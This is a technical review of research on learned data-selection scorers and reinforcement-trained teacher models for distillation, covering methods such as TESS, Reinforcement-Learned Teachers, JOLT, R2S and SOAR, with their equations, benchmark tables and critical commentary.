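The weights are most useful in the second row, where the harmful example is gone and the three useful ones remain. Further training makes the selection worse, even though the loss keeps improving. A researcher could stop early, but would have to find the right moment by trial and error.

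Du and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of examples if the values stay fixed, one value is the highest and each example has its own weight. In practice the concentration is milder, partly because an example's usefulness declines as the student learns it and a network gives similar weights to similar examples, according to their earlier paper on selecting synthetic images. Even so, a single image in that paper held between 5% and 25% of the total weight in a batch of 64 or 256. Because so few examples dominated each batch, the selector's gradients were also very noisy. Using larger batches and more informative inputs together helped substantially, but either change alone made little or no difference.

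Concentration may also be less of a problem when the weights apply to whole data sources. In one of Pan and colleagues' tests, the target data was 60% Chinese and 40% English, and the training data was split evenly. The learned weights settled close to 60:40 instead of moving entirely to one language. This is probably because both students kept training on the reweighted data. Giving Chinese more weight made student $u$ better at Chinese, which lowered the value of further Chinese examples. However, Du and colleagues found that when every example had its own weight, most weights shrank towards zero even when the students kept training.

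### Easy features and shortcuts

The second fault concerns the features by which a scorer judges examples, such as their length or their similarity to the target data. Suppose a simple scorer adds up two features, $w_i=\beta_0+\beta_e e_i+\beta_h h_i$, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $c_e$ and $c_h$ be their covariances with the values $\Delta_i$. Du and colleagues call $e$ the easy feature because its covariance is larger. For $N$ examples, the derivative of the ScaleBiO loss with respect to either coefficient is

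$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\beta_k}=-\frac{N}{S}\,c_k$$

If $c_e=0.8$ and $c_h=0.2$, each step changes the easy coefficient four times as much as the hard one. The covariances are fixed, so the ratio stays the same no matter how much the scorer already relies on the easy feature.

The danger is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that works in its training data but not elsewhere. If most unsafe examples in one data set happen to be short, a scorer can do well there by rejecting short examples. But it would then keep the unsafe examples in a data set where they are long.

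### Matching each example's value

TESS uses the same values but gives the scorer a different loss:

1. Train student $u$ on the training data, with equal weights.
2. Train student $\theta$, another copy of the same model, on the training data and the target data together.
3. Freeze both students and compute $\Delta_i$ for every training example.
4. Train the scorer $s_\phi$ to predict these values by minimising the squared error, $\frac1N\sum_i\big(s_\phi(x_i)-\Delta_i\big)^2$.

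Du and colleagues call this pointwise value matching. Each example has its own target, so raising one example's score no longer means lowering another's. In the four-example case, the targets would stay at 4, 3, 2 and −1 throughout training. The network can only output numbers between 0 and 1, so it could not match these values exactly, but it could still put the examples in order. Training the students one after the other also reduced peak memory from 188 to 157 gigabytes.

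Du and colleagues argue that squared error also reduces shortcut learning. If the two features are uncorrelated, the derivative becomes $-2(c_k-\beta_k)$, which shrinks to zero as the scorer fits the feature. They prove that in this case the difference between the squared gradients of the easy and hard features shrinks exponentially, whereas with the ScaleBiO loss it never shrinks.

This is true, but it doesn't explain much, and the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Starting from zero, squared error moves both coefficients the same fraction of the way towards $c_e$ and $c_h$, so their ratio is 4:1 at every step, as with the ScaleBiO loss. Selection depends only on how the scorer ranks the examples, so the two scorers would choose the same ones. If both features are positively correlated with the value and with each other, squared error even ends up relying relatively more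 on the easy feature than the ScaleBiO loss does.

TESS also doesn't directly optimise the student's final result. The values come from two students trained before any selection, and the scorer's loss doesn't depend on how well a student performs after training on the selected examples. In this respect, $\Delta_i$ is like a proxy reward. For instance, it may overrate near-duplicates, because two copies of a useful example both get a high value even if the second adds little.

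The scorer receives ten numbers describing each example, not the text itself. Eight are distances to the target data, four measured between the language model's internal representations and four between gradients. The other two are the example's loss and the size of its gradient. For the safety tests, Du and colleagues added an eleventh input, which shows whether the example contains numbers or words such as "list" and "calculate". Distances to a target can mean much the same thing in many data sets, which probably helps the scorer transfer. The disadvantage is that a language model has to compute a gradient for every example the scorer rates, whereas DataRater's small scorer works directly from the text.

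### A controlled test with unsafe examples

To see whether the loss matters, Du and colleagues mixed 2,575 school mathematics problems from the data set GSM8K with 1,125 harmful requests that had harmful answers. The target data was 100 harmful requests with refusals. After training, they counted how many of the 1,125 lowest-scoring examples were unsafe. If examples were picked at random, about 30% would be unsafe.

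With squared error, the scorer found 98.6% of the unsafe examples in its training data and 98.0% in a new set of the same kind. With the ScaleBiO loss, accuracy rose and then fell to around 60% on both sets, as the four-example case would suggest. This was an easy test, because mathematics problems are very different from harmful requests.

A second version tested for shortcuts by adding three artificial features that helped identify unsafe examples in the training data but were misleading in the new data. The table shows the share of unsafe examples found when the shortcut was strong. "Early" and "late" mean after 20% and 80% of the scorer's training.

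| Method | New data, early | New data, late | Training data, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| TESS with squared error | 79.4% | 85.0% | 99.6% |
| TESS with the ScaleBiO loss | 72.4% | 46.3% | 84.7% |
| ScaleBiO, with all models training together | 78.8% | 32.4% | 76.0% |

ScaleBiO was almost as good as TESS early on but ended up close to chance. Some of this decline must come from the first fault, since accuracy also fell on the training data. But the gap between training data and new data widened from 15 to 44 percentage points, which fits a growing reliance on the shortcut. Squared error did not remove the problem, as its scorer still did 15 points worse on new data than on training data.

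### Transfer to another data set

The main transfer test used Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of instructions with answers. Most of their examples look harmless, but earlier research had found that training on some harmless lists and arithmetic can weaken a chatbot's refusals. Du and colleagues trained a scorer on one collection and used it to pick the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples from the other. They then fine-tuned a chatbot on them and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. A higher rate meant the scorer was better at finding damaging examples.

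The next table gives the rate averaged over three chatbots, both collections and three sets of harmful requests. Bi-Anchoring is a hand-designed method that ranks examples by their distance from the target data. Bi-Anchoring and random selection need no training on a collection, so each has the same result in both columns. SEAL is the simpler version of ScaleBiO without a second student.

| Method | Scorer trained on the same collection | Scorer trained on the other collection |
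|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Bi-Anchoring | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Network with the SEAL loss | 33.8% | 25.8% |
| Network with the ScaleBiO loss | 32.7% | 23.9% |
| TESS | 53.6% | 48.5% |

On a new collection, the networks with the older losses did worse than random selection, while TESS lost only about 5 points. But with Llama 3 as the chatbot, the transferred TESS scorer reached 43.2%, compared with 54.3% for Bi-Anchoring.

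Du and colleagues changed only the loss in TESS and repeated the test with the chatbot Qwen2.5. The transferred scorer reached 53.5% with squared error and 28.9% with the ScaleBiO loss, about the same as random selection (28.4%). This is the clearest evidence that the loss contributed to the failure.

Selecting examples with the scorer also worked better than selecting them directly by the values it learned from. Picking the examples with the lowest $\Delta_i$ gave a rate of 41.0%, compared with 59.2% for a scorer trained on the same collection. On Alpaca, the raw values did worse than random selection. The values are probably noisy, and noise matters most at the extremes, such as the lowest 1,000 of 52,002 examples. A small network with only a few inputs can't reproduce most of that noise, so it averages much of it out.

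These tests show that TESS can find damaging examples, but not that a chatbot trained without those examples would be safer, which is what a developer would want to know.

### From a subset to a full corpus

Du and colleagues also tested a more ordinary use. They trained scorers on 50,000 examples from Tulu V2, a mixed collection of instructions, then had them select from all 197,000 examples in the collection. The student, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1,000 to 20,000 selected examples. LESS and RDS+ are existing methods that rank examples by a fixed measure of relevance to the target. Scores are averages over three selection sizes.

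| Method | GSM8K mathematics problems | Codex programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 15.2% | 27.9% |
| LESS | 21.3% | 26.6% |
| RDS+ | 20.9% | 28.2% |
| Network with the SEAL loss | 18.9% | 25.9% |
| Network with the ScaleBiO loss | 18.4% | 26.6% |
| TESS | 23.9% | 29.1% |

TESS was clearly best in mathematics. In programming, it beat random selection by about 1 point, or fewer than two of the 148 test problems. Training took 13.4 hours. The version of ScaleBiO that gives each example its own weight has to train on the full collection, and it took 59.8 hours.

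The networks trained with the older losses also beat random selection in mathematics, by more than 3 points, although three quarters of the collection was new to them. So the older losses can produce a scorer that works on new data from the same source, and the networks failed clearly only when the data set changed.

### From small to large students

Training the scorer was about six times as fast with a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as with the 7-billion-parameter model that the scorer would select data for. On a new collection, the scorer trained with the small model led to unsafe answers 44.8% of the time, compared with 53.5% for the one trained with the large model. Du and colleagues describe this as retaining 84% of the performance. But random selection already gives 28.4%, so the small model preserved about 65% of the improvement over random selection, which is still useful given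 the faster training. *CoLoR-Filter* (2024), an earlier method for selecting pretraining text, also used small auxiliary models to choose data for larger models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

Both models in the TESS test belong to the same family, and transfer between families may be harder. Pan and colleagues found that source weights learned with Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters also helped the 70-billion version, whose score on a ten-point chatbot test rose from 7.85 to 8.05. But the weights learned with different families differed widely. Pan and colleagues suggest that each family's pretraining data leaves different gaps, which need different examples to fill. Du and colleagues did not test whether a scorer trained with Llama can score data for Qwen, and they did not try TESS on pretraining, which uses thousands of times more text.

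### Other explanations for the failures

Driss and colleagues weighted new Arena votes with a rule learned directly from the trained student's results, so direct optimisation does not have to fail. They attribute some earlier failures to meta-gradients that covered too few student updates, but that explanation can't apply to the ScaleBiO loss, which doesn't unroll the student's updates. The two diagnoses may apply to different methods.

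Driss and colleagues also use a different training loss. They don't divide by the total weight, so an example can gain weight whenever it helps the student, even if others help more. This may have prevented the competition between examples that Du and colleagues describe, but nobody has compared Driss and colleagues' rule with TESS on a new data set.

The goal also stayed the same in all of the TESS transfer tests. The scorer that moved from Alpaca to Dolly used the same 100 refusals as its target, and mathematics and programming each had their own scorer. Eight of the scorer's inputs are distances to the target data, so researchers could easily replace the target examples without changing the scorer. If a scorer trained for mathematics then chose good examples for programming, it would have learned how closeness to a target relates to usefulness in general, and a new goal would require only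 new target examples.

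## Reinforcement-Learned Teachers: explanations written for a student model

A data selector can only choose among existing examples, but a language model can write new ones. One common form of distillation trains a small model on a large model's written reasoning. The large model has usually been trained by reinforcement learning to get answers right, which makes it better at solving problems but not necessarily at teaching. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) of Sakana AI trained a model only to explain, an approach the company calls "learning to teach, not solve". Their teacher receives a problem and its solution, then writes the reasoning that leads from one to the other.

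Having the solution makes the teacher's task much easier. When a model is rewarded for correct answers, it has nothing to learn from while every attempt fails. But a model that has the solution can write some explanation of every problem, and a suitable reward can rank these explanations even while all of them are poor.

### The two reward terms

To score an explanation $t$ of a question $q$ with solution $s$, the program passes the text through a student model $\pi_S$ and records the probabilities it gives to each token. The first term measures how likely the student finds the solution once it has the explanation:

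$$r^{\text{SS}}=\text{avg}\,\log\pi_S(s\mid q,t)+\alpha\,\min\,\log\pi_S(s\mid q,t)$$

The average and the minimum are over the tokens of the solution. The second term measures how surprising the explanation would be to a student that has only the question:

$$r^{\text{KL}}=\text{avg}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T(t\mid q,s)\,\|\,\pi_S(t\mid q)\big)+\alpha\,\max\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T(t\mid q,s)\,\|\,\pi_S(t\mid q)\big)$$

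At each token of the explanation, $r^{\text{KL}}$ compares the predictions of the teacher $\pi_T$, which has the solution, with those of the student, which has only the question and the explanation so far. The reward is $r^{\text{SS}}-\lambda r^{\text{KL}}$, with $\lambda=3$ and $\alpha=0.01$.

The first term alone would reward the teacher for repeating the answer. Suppose the solution is the single token "12", which the student gives a probability of 0.1 from the question alone. A good explanation raises this to 0.8, so the first term is $\log 0.8\approx-0.22$. An "explanation" that consists only of "12" raises it to 0.99, for a first term of −0.01, which is better. But the teacher was certain to write "12" and the student gave it a probability of 0.1, so the second term for the copied answer is $\log(1/0.1)\approx2.30$. If the good explanation has an average divergence of 0.1, its total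 reward is about −0.52, against −6.92 for the copy. (This leaves out the small minimum and maximum terms.)

The maximum keeps the teacher from offsetting a leap in logic with easy sentences. If one of 100 tokens has a divergence of 5 and the rest have zero, the average is 0.05. Adding another 100 tokens with zero divergence halves the average but leaves the maximum at 5.

Cetin and colleagues confirmed both effects by training new teachers without these parts of the reward. Without the second term, the teacher learned to copy the solution into its explanation. Students trained on these explanations averaged 34.10% on three benchmarks, below the 39.17% they scored before training. Without the minimum and maximum, explanations became repetitive and nearly twice as long as the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Students trained on them still averaged 47.43%, compared with 49.50%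 for the full reward.

However, some problems depend on a trick that no student would predict from the question, and the second term penalises that step, so a teacher could lose reward for including the idea that the student most needs.

Pedagogical RL, a related method from 2026, combines the two aims differently. According to *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026), the teacher has a reference solution but must solve the problem in its own way. Its reward is the correctness of the result multiplied by a score for how predictable the steps are to a fixed student. If wrong answers score zero for correctness, they earn no reward, however predictable their steps are.

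### A student that does not learn

The student used to compute this reward is a fixed model with 7 billion parameters. It reads each explanation but doesn't train on it, and it never replies, unlike a student in a dialogue. The reward therefore measures whether the solution looks likely to the student given the explanation, which is only a proxy for whether the student could solve the next problem alone. Sundaram and colleagues' problem-writing teacher, by contrast, gets its reward from students that train on its problems.

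Scoring explanations with the proxy takes little compute. Generating them took more than 90% of the teacher's training time, and the whole experiment ran on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

To test the proxy, Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations of each problem just before its reinforcement learning began. They ranked each problem's explanations by reward, grouped those of the same rank into a data set, and trained a student on each of the 16 data sets. The correlation between rank and student performance was over 0.89. The reward therefore predicts well which large set of explanations will help a student more, though it may be much less reliable for choosing between two explanations of one problem.

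### Results against a much larger model

The teacher started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cetin and colleagues trained it for 125 steps on problems from a set of about 17,000 in mathematics and programming, then had it write explanations for the full set. They trained students of 7 and 32 billion parameters on these explanations. The main comparison was with Bespoke, a data set of the same problems with reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, a model of 671 billion parameters, wrote and another language model tidied up.

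| Student | Source of the explanations | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | None | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.17% |
| 7 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.60% |
| 7 billion | Trained 7-billion teacher | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.50% |
| 32 billion | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% | 53.23% |
| 32 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% | 71.47% |
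| 32 billion | Trained 7-billion teacher | 66.7% | 93.4% | 59.6% | 73.23% |

A teacher about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1 did at least as well, which is impressive. It is less certain that it did better. Each student answered the 30 AIME problems only once, so the larger student's lead there is 20 correct answers to 19. That one problem accounts for almost two thirds of the difference between 73.23 and 71.47.

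With only 1,000 training examples, the lead was larger. The 32-billion-parameter student averaged 71.37% with the trained teacher's explanations and 65.60% with DeepSeek-R1's. The 7-billion-parameter student averaged 47.43% with the trained teacher's and 42.37% with DeepSeek-R1's. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter student did slightly worse with the trained teacher (34.6% against 36.1%), while the 32-billion-parameter students were about equal.

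The results with 32-billion-parameter students also test whether the teaching transfers to a different student, because the reward came from a 7-billion-parameter model. The teacher's explanations helped a student more than four times as large, which the teacher could not have matched at solving problems. However, both sizes belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and for the larger student Cetin and colleagues generated up to 16 explanations per problem to find one within the length limit.

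### How much the teacher's training added

Before reinforcement learning, the small teacher trained briefly on examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to learn the new format, and the fixed student used to compute the reward had trained on them too. The relevant control is therefore the teacher after this warm-up. When the researchers used the reward to choose the best of its 16 explanations per problem, students gained 90% of the improvement that R1's reasoning gave, for an average score of about 45.9%. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 49.5%. So with this selection, a barely trained teacher could provide most of the gain over the original student.

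The same 7-billion-parameter model was a much worse teacher when trained to solve problems instead of explaining them. Students trained first on a teacher's text and then by reinforcement learning on competition problems. They scored 38.60% with the solver's raw reasoning, 43.93% with that reasoning cleaned up by GPT-4.1 mini, and 50.53% with the trained teacher's explanations. The solver apparently lacked the trained teacher's warm-up on R1's reasoning, so the difference in reward may not explain the whole gap.

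### A new kind of problem

Cetin and colleagues tested task transfer with the countdown game, in which the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The teacher, which had not trained on this game, was given 16,000 countdown problems with their solutions and wrote explanations for them. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on these explanations did better than one trained directly on the game by reinforcement learning, which solved 50.8% of the test problems.

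Reinforcement learning was not a very strong baseline here. A student trained on other problems, but never on countdown, solved 49.2% of the countdown problems. A model trained directly with reinforcement learning solved almost the same problems as a student trained on R1's reasoning. Cetin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to reason at greater length.

This is good evidence that the teacher could write useful explanations in a new domain. It is weaker evidence that the skill came from the outer loop, because no student was trained on countdown explanations that the teacher wrote before reinforcement learning. Explaining a countdown solution is also easier than finding one, and a program can generate the solutions. The method doesn't apply in fields where nobody has the solutions.

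### Why a well-informed teacher can fail

The student model in the reward above reads text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, which became common in 2026, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher scores it token by token. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely otherwise. In self-distillation, one model takes both roles, and the copy acting as teacher receives extra information, such as a worked solution.

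This extra information can make a teacher succeed in ways that teach the student nothing. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a toy problem. A student has to write a string of identical bits, but at first it chooses each bit at random. For ten bits, it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's attempt and writes that bit in every position, so it always succeeds. But the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and none of the earlier bits predict it, so averaged over many attempts, the teacher's advice at every position is 50:50, which is what the student does already.

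The problem also occurs outside toy cases. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes experiments in which giving the teacher extra information reduced accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms for models that reason at length. The same information helped ordinary instruction-following models. Three methods from October 2026 are meant to make the teacher's scores more useful, and each trains the teacher toward a different goal.

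### Training teacher and student together

Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, asked which teacher would move the student in the direction of higher reward. One sufficient answer is

$$\pi_T^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_S(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

where $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of token $a$, meaning how much better than average the student does if it writes that token next, and $\beta$ controls how far the teacher departs from the student. Suppose the student is equally likely to write either of two tokens, and one always leads it to a correct answer while the other never does. The advantages are then 0.5 and −0.5. With $\beta=1$, the ideal teacher gives the better token a probability of 73%, not 100%. The best teacher in this sense is a slightly improved version of the student.

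Measuring the advantages would take too much compute, because they depend on how the student would continue from every point. The practical method, JOLT, therefore rewards the teacher for correct answers in its own attempts and penalises divergence from the student. One model is both teacher and student, and it learns from both roles at once. The proof covers only the ideal teacher and a student that learns separately, so it does not guarantee that the combined training works.

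On MATH, a set of competition problems, a student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 62.95% with an unoptimised self-teacher and 72.10% with JOLT. Both parts of the teacher's training helped, since rewarding the teacher only for correct answers gave 67.87% and training it only to stay close to the student gave 65.39%. JOLT+, which adds a direct reward for the student's own answers, reached 73.80%, compared with 66.52% for the same student rewards without teacher training.

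These gains are large, but Ardywibowo and colleagues point out two possible causes. Better scoring may explain only part of the improvement, because the teacher and student share parameters, so training the teacher on problems with the solution provided also changes the student.

JOLT needed the student reward to outperform ordinary reinforcement learning on longer tasks. In AppWorld, where the model operates simulated apps, JOLT passed 51.9% of the tests, ordinary reinforcement learning 62.2% and JOLT+ 72.1%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the unoptimised self-teacher lowered the share of tasks solved in one attempt from 5.2% to 2.8%. JOLT raised it to 6.6%, ordinary reinforcement learning to 8.3% and JOLT+ to 11.0%.

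No experiment tested whether the teacher's skill transfers. Each model taught only itself, and training restarted for every benchmark. Because the teacher follows one student's progress, it may learn little that can be reused.

### Continuing from the student's partial reasoning

A teacher that solves problems well on its own may do worse when continuing someone else's half-finished attempt. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect and then trained a teacher to continue such attempts. They cut off a student's attempts at random points between 15% and 85% of the way through and had the teacher finish them without deleting anything. The teacher earned a reward if the final answer was correct. After 128 training steps, they froze the teacher and used it for on-policy distillation.

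The table compares this prepared teacher with the original 4-billion-parameter model and with a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to solve problems from the start. The student has 1.7 billion parameters. In the last column, the teacher also took over the student's attempt for a short passage, at most twice, where the teacher would have written a word such as "Wait" and the student would not. All figures are average accuracies on eight mathematics benchmarks.

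| Teacher | Teacher alone, from the start | Teacher, from the student's partial reasoning | Student, with scoring only | Student, with scoring and takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80% | 53.66% | 39.96% | 45.33% |
| Trained to solve problems | 61.60% | 54.15% | 39.37% | 45.35% |
| Prepared on partial reasoning | 60.20% | 56.70% | 41.26% | 47.65% |

Ordinary training raised the teacher's own accuracy by 3.8 points but did not help its student. The prepared teacher solved problems slightly less well than the ordinarily trained one but produced better students. Its students beat the original teacher's by a fairly modest 1.3 points with scoring only and 2.3 points with takeovers. Letting the original teacher take over added 5.4 points, more than twice as much as preparing it did.

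Unlike JOLT, this method produces a reusable teacher. Ma and colleagues trained the prepared teacher only on attempts by the 1.7-billion-parameter student, then used it to teach a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The smaller student reached 30.80%, compared with 29.02% with the original teacher and 29.64% with the ordinarily trained one. The larger student also scored about 2 points higher with the prepared teacher than with the ordinarily trained one under each of two other distillation methods. The benefit therefore transferred to another student, though the smaller student's gain was small and all the models came from the Qwen3 family. Every problem was in mathematics, so transfer to other tasks is untested.

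### Correcting the teacher's scores

In longer tasks, a teacher's scores can encourage a student to waste time. If an agent in a simulated house thinks "maybe I should look once more", the thought is reasonable by itself, and the teacher gives it a fairly high probability. But the agent has only 30 turns, and a student that keeps looking runs out of them. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, from NVIDIA, tried to correct this before distillation with a method called R2S:

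1. The untrained student attempts the training tasks, and the program finds the turns where its reasoning differs most from what the teacher would expect.
2. The teacher takes over from up to 2,400 of these points, eight times each.
3. A vote among the takeovers or a language-model judge picks out those that seem to have finished the task, and the shortest becomes the reference.
4. The original teacher scores the rest of the student's attempt with the reference in view.
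5. A copy of the teacher learns to give the same scores without the reference. This copy then scores the student in ordinary distillation.

The copy learns to imitate the judgement the original teacher would have made if it had known one way to finish, so its training uses no measure of the student's progress. R2S has a teacher with trained parameters but no outer loop in the usual sense.

The three environments are ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (simulated shopping) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments). On average across these environments and two students, the success rate of R2S students was 17.8 percentage points higher than that of the uncorrected teacher's students when the teacher had 9 billion parameters. With a different, 30-billion-parameter model as the teacher, the difference was 9.8 points. The next table shows the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter student with the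 9-billion-parameter teacher.

| Teacher | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 65.8% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Fine-tuned to imitate its own selected takeovers | 76.8% | 46.7% | 41.0% |
| R2S | 81.9% | 55.9% | 47.8% |

Fine-tuning the teacher on its own selected takeovers produced more than half of the average gain, and the corrected scores added about 7 points. The corrected scores also seem to have changed behaviour as intended. The share of ALFWorld attempts that ran out of turns fell from 34.3% to 19.5% on household tasks similar to those in training, and most of the turns saved came from less searching.

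Zhao and Yu argue that the teacher remains capable in situations where the student goes wrong, but the WebShop results only partly support this. In the later stages of attempts, the teacher's takeovers succeeded 10.2% of the time, which is better than the student's 6.1% but still not reliable. The method works because only one in eight takeovers has to succeed.

R2S also worked when a 4-billion-parameter model taught a copy of itself. Success rose from 49.9% to 72.7% on ALFWorld, from 33.3% to 58.1% on WebShop and from 28.2% to 42.4% on ScienceWorld. The student started from the original model, and the corrected teacher was a separate, frozen copy, so the improvement had to come through the teacher's scores. JOLT's experiments could not establish this for a model that shares parameters between teacher and student.

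Each teacher taught only its own student in its own environment, and each combination got a new correction, with up to 19,200 takeovers. The students did better on types of ScienceWorld task they had not practised (43.0% against 30.3% for the 4-billion student), but, as with Cheng and colleagues' reward formulas, this tested the student's skill and not the teacher's. A teacher corrected for the 4-billion student could fairly easily be used to score the 2-billion one, which would show whether one correction could serve several students. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *AI代理反覆搜尋、任務做不完？*, points out that there is no comparison of total cost that includes the takeovers and the teacher's fine-tuning.

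## SOAR: practice problems rewarded by measured progress

SOAR (Self-Optimization via Asymmetric RL), by Sundaram and colleagues, trains a teacher to write practice problems. The teacher earns a reward if a student that trains on them gets better at much harder problems. It is given neither those harder problems nor their solutions, whereas Sakana AI's teacher could explain every problem because it had the solution. SOAR appeared in January 2026 and was later a spotlight paper at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

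### Why failed attempts teach nothing

SOAR's students learn by RLOO, short for "REINFORCE leave-one-out", which compares several answers to the same problem, as GRPO does. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other answers in its group:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{g-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

where $g$ is the size of the group. If one of 32 answers is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each of the others −1/31. If all 32 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so there is nothing to reinforce.

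Suppose a student has a 1 in 400 chance of solving a problem on each attempt. A group of 32 answers then includes a correct one about 8% of the time. Using groups of 128 raises this to 27% but takes four times as much computation.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several remedies for a model that never found a correct answer on a graph-search task. Denser rewards, incentives for varied answers and better credit assignment all failed. Adding easier examples to the training data worked without any change to the learning algorithm.

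But someone has to supply the easier examples, and Sundaram and colleagues wanted to find out whether the model could write them itself. A model that can't solve a difficult calculus problem may still be able to write exercises on the chain rule.

### The two loops

The teacher and the student start as copies of the same language model. Each round of the outer loop has four steps:

1. The teacher writes 256 problems with answers, and the program divides them into four sets of 64.
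2. Four copies of the current student train on each set by RLOO. They take 10 training steps, with eight problems per step and 32 answers per problem.
3. Each trained copy gives one answer to each of 64 real hard problems, drawn at random from a training pool. Its gain is its accuracy minus that of the current student on the same problems.
4. The average gain of the four copies becomes the reward for every problem in their set. The teacher then learns by RLOO, which compares the four sets with one another and needs no meta-gradient.

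The program normally discards the trained students and starts the next round from the same student as before.

The teacher always gets the same instruction, which names some areas of mathematics and specifies a format. Sundaram and colleagues left out example problems to see what the reward could achieve alone. In early trials, teachers that received examples also tended to copy them.

The program doesn't check whether the teacher's answers are correct. It only rejects text without a readable question and answer, and samples again until it has 256 usable problems. This filtering divides the probability of each usable problem by $Z$, the teacher's overall chance of writing something usable. $Z$ depends on the teacher's parameters, so it could distort the update. In RLOO it cancels, because the advantages in a group add up to zero:

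$$\sum_i A_i\nabla\log\frac{\pi(x_i)}{Z}=\sum_i A_i\nabla\log\pi(x_i)-\Big(\sum_i A_i\Big)\nabla\log Z=\sum_i A_i\nabla\log\pi(x_i)$$

where $\pi(x_i)$ is the probability that the teacher writes problem $x_i$. Sundaram and colleagues also tried having the teacher write the question and the answer in separate turns, which makes filtering unnecessary. Those teachers' problems helped students less.

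### One more correct answer out of 64

The rewards are very small. If the current student solves 1 of the 64 hard problems and a trained copy solves 2, the gain is $1/64\approx0.0156$. A lucky answer could produce the same gain, so the program averages the gain over four students. If only one of the four solves the extra problem, the reward is 0.0039.

Suppose the students trained on the four sets solve on average 1, 0.25, 0 and −0.25 more problems than before. The advantages of the sets are then 1, 0, −0.33 and −0.67. The teacher becomes more likely to generate each problem in the best set, including any useless ones. Useful problems appear in the better sets more often, so they stand out after many rounds.

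When the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, the program replaces the current student with a trained one. One extra correct answer would put a single student above this threshold, but the three rounds involve 48 students, who together need at least 31 extra correct answers, or about two for every three students. The program chooses the student with the median gain from the current round's best problem set, since the student with the highest gain may have been lucky. It also saves the 64 problems in that set.

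After a promotion, the teacher earns a reward only for progress beyond the promoted student's level. In one run, the reward rose from round 18 to round 27, when the first promotion occurred. It then dropped, and the second promotion occurred at about round 86. No run had more than four promotions in up to 200 rounds. Teachers trained without promotions wrote less useful problems.

### Results on hard mathematics problems

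All the experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. Sundaram and colleagues had it attempt every problem in three collections 128 times and kept those it never solved. This left 719 of 5,000 problems from MATH, 1,428 of 4,768 from HARP and 316 of 674 from OlympiadBench, the last two being collections of competition problems. They used half of each group for training and half for the final test. They took the MATH problems from the official test set because the model had probably seen some of the official training problems before. It solved 60% of the training set but only 37% of the test set.

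The main measure is pass@32, the percentage of test problems for which at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct. If each answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{32}$. The original model's scores in the table are above zero because $p can be above zero even for a problem the model failed 128 times. For example, a problem with $p=1/400$ has a 73% chance of meeting that selection criterion, and the model would still solve it within 32 attempts about 8% of the time.

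For each of the other rows, new copies of the model were trained on the hard training problems, with or without additional problems. The saved problems are those that led to promotions. The new problems are 128 that the teacher wrote after its training ended.

| Additional training problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| None, hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
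| Saved problems, teacher trained on MATH | 18.9% | – | 10.6% |
| Saved problems, teacher trained on HARP | – | 12.3% | 12.0% |
| New problems, teacher trained on MATH | 19.1% | – | 9.0% |
| New problems, teacher trained on HARP | – | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| New problems, teacher trained with a proxy reward | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 128 random MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| 128 random HARP problems | 23.0% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
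| All 6,750 official MATH training problems | 22.0% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

Students that used the saved problems scored 9.3 percentage points higher on MATH and 4.2 higher on HARP (before rounding) than students trained directly on the hard problems. On MATH, they solved about 68 of the 360 test problems within 32 attempts each, compared with 35 problems after direct training. A single attempt still succeeded only 1.7% of the time, up from 0.5%.

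The MATH students practised on the saved problems for 64 steps and then trained only on the hard ones. They kept improving after the switch, whereas students that started on the hard problems soon stopped improving. The saved problems, which were easier, therefore seem to have made the hard ones learnable.

The saved problems came from only two of the four SOAR runs on each data set, apparently ones with several promotions, so their results may be better than a typical run's. But the new problems came from all four teachers, and the results with them were just as good on MATH and about a point worse on HARP.

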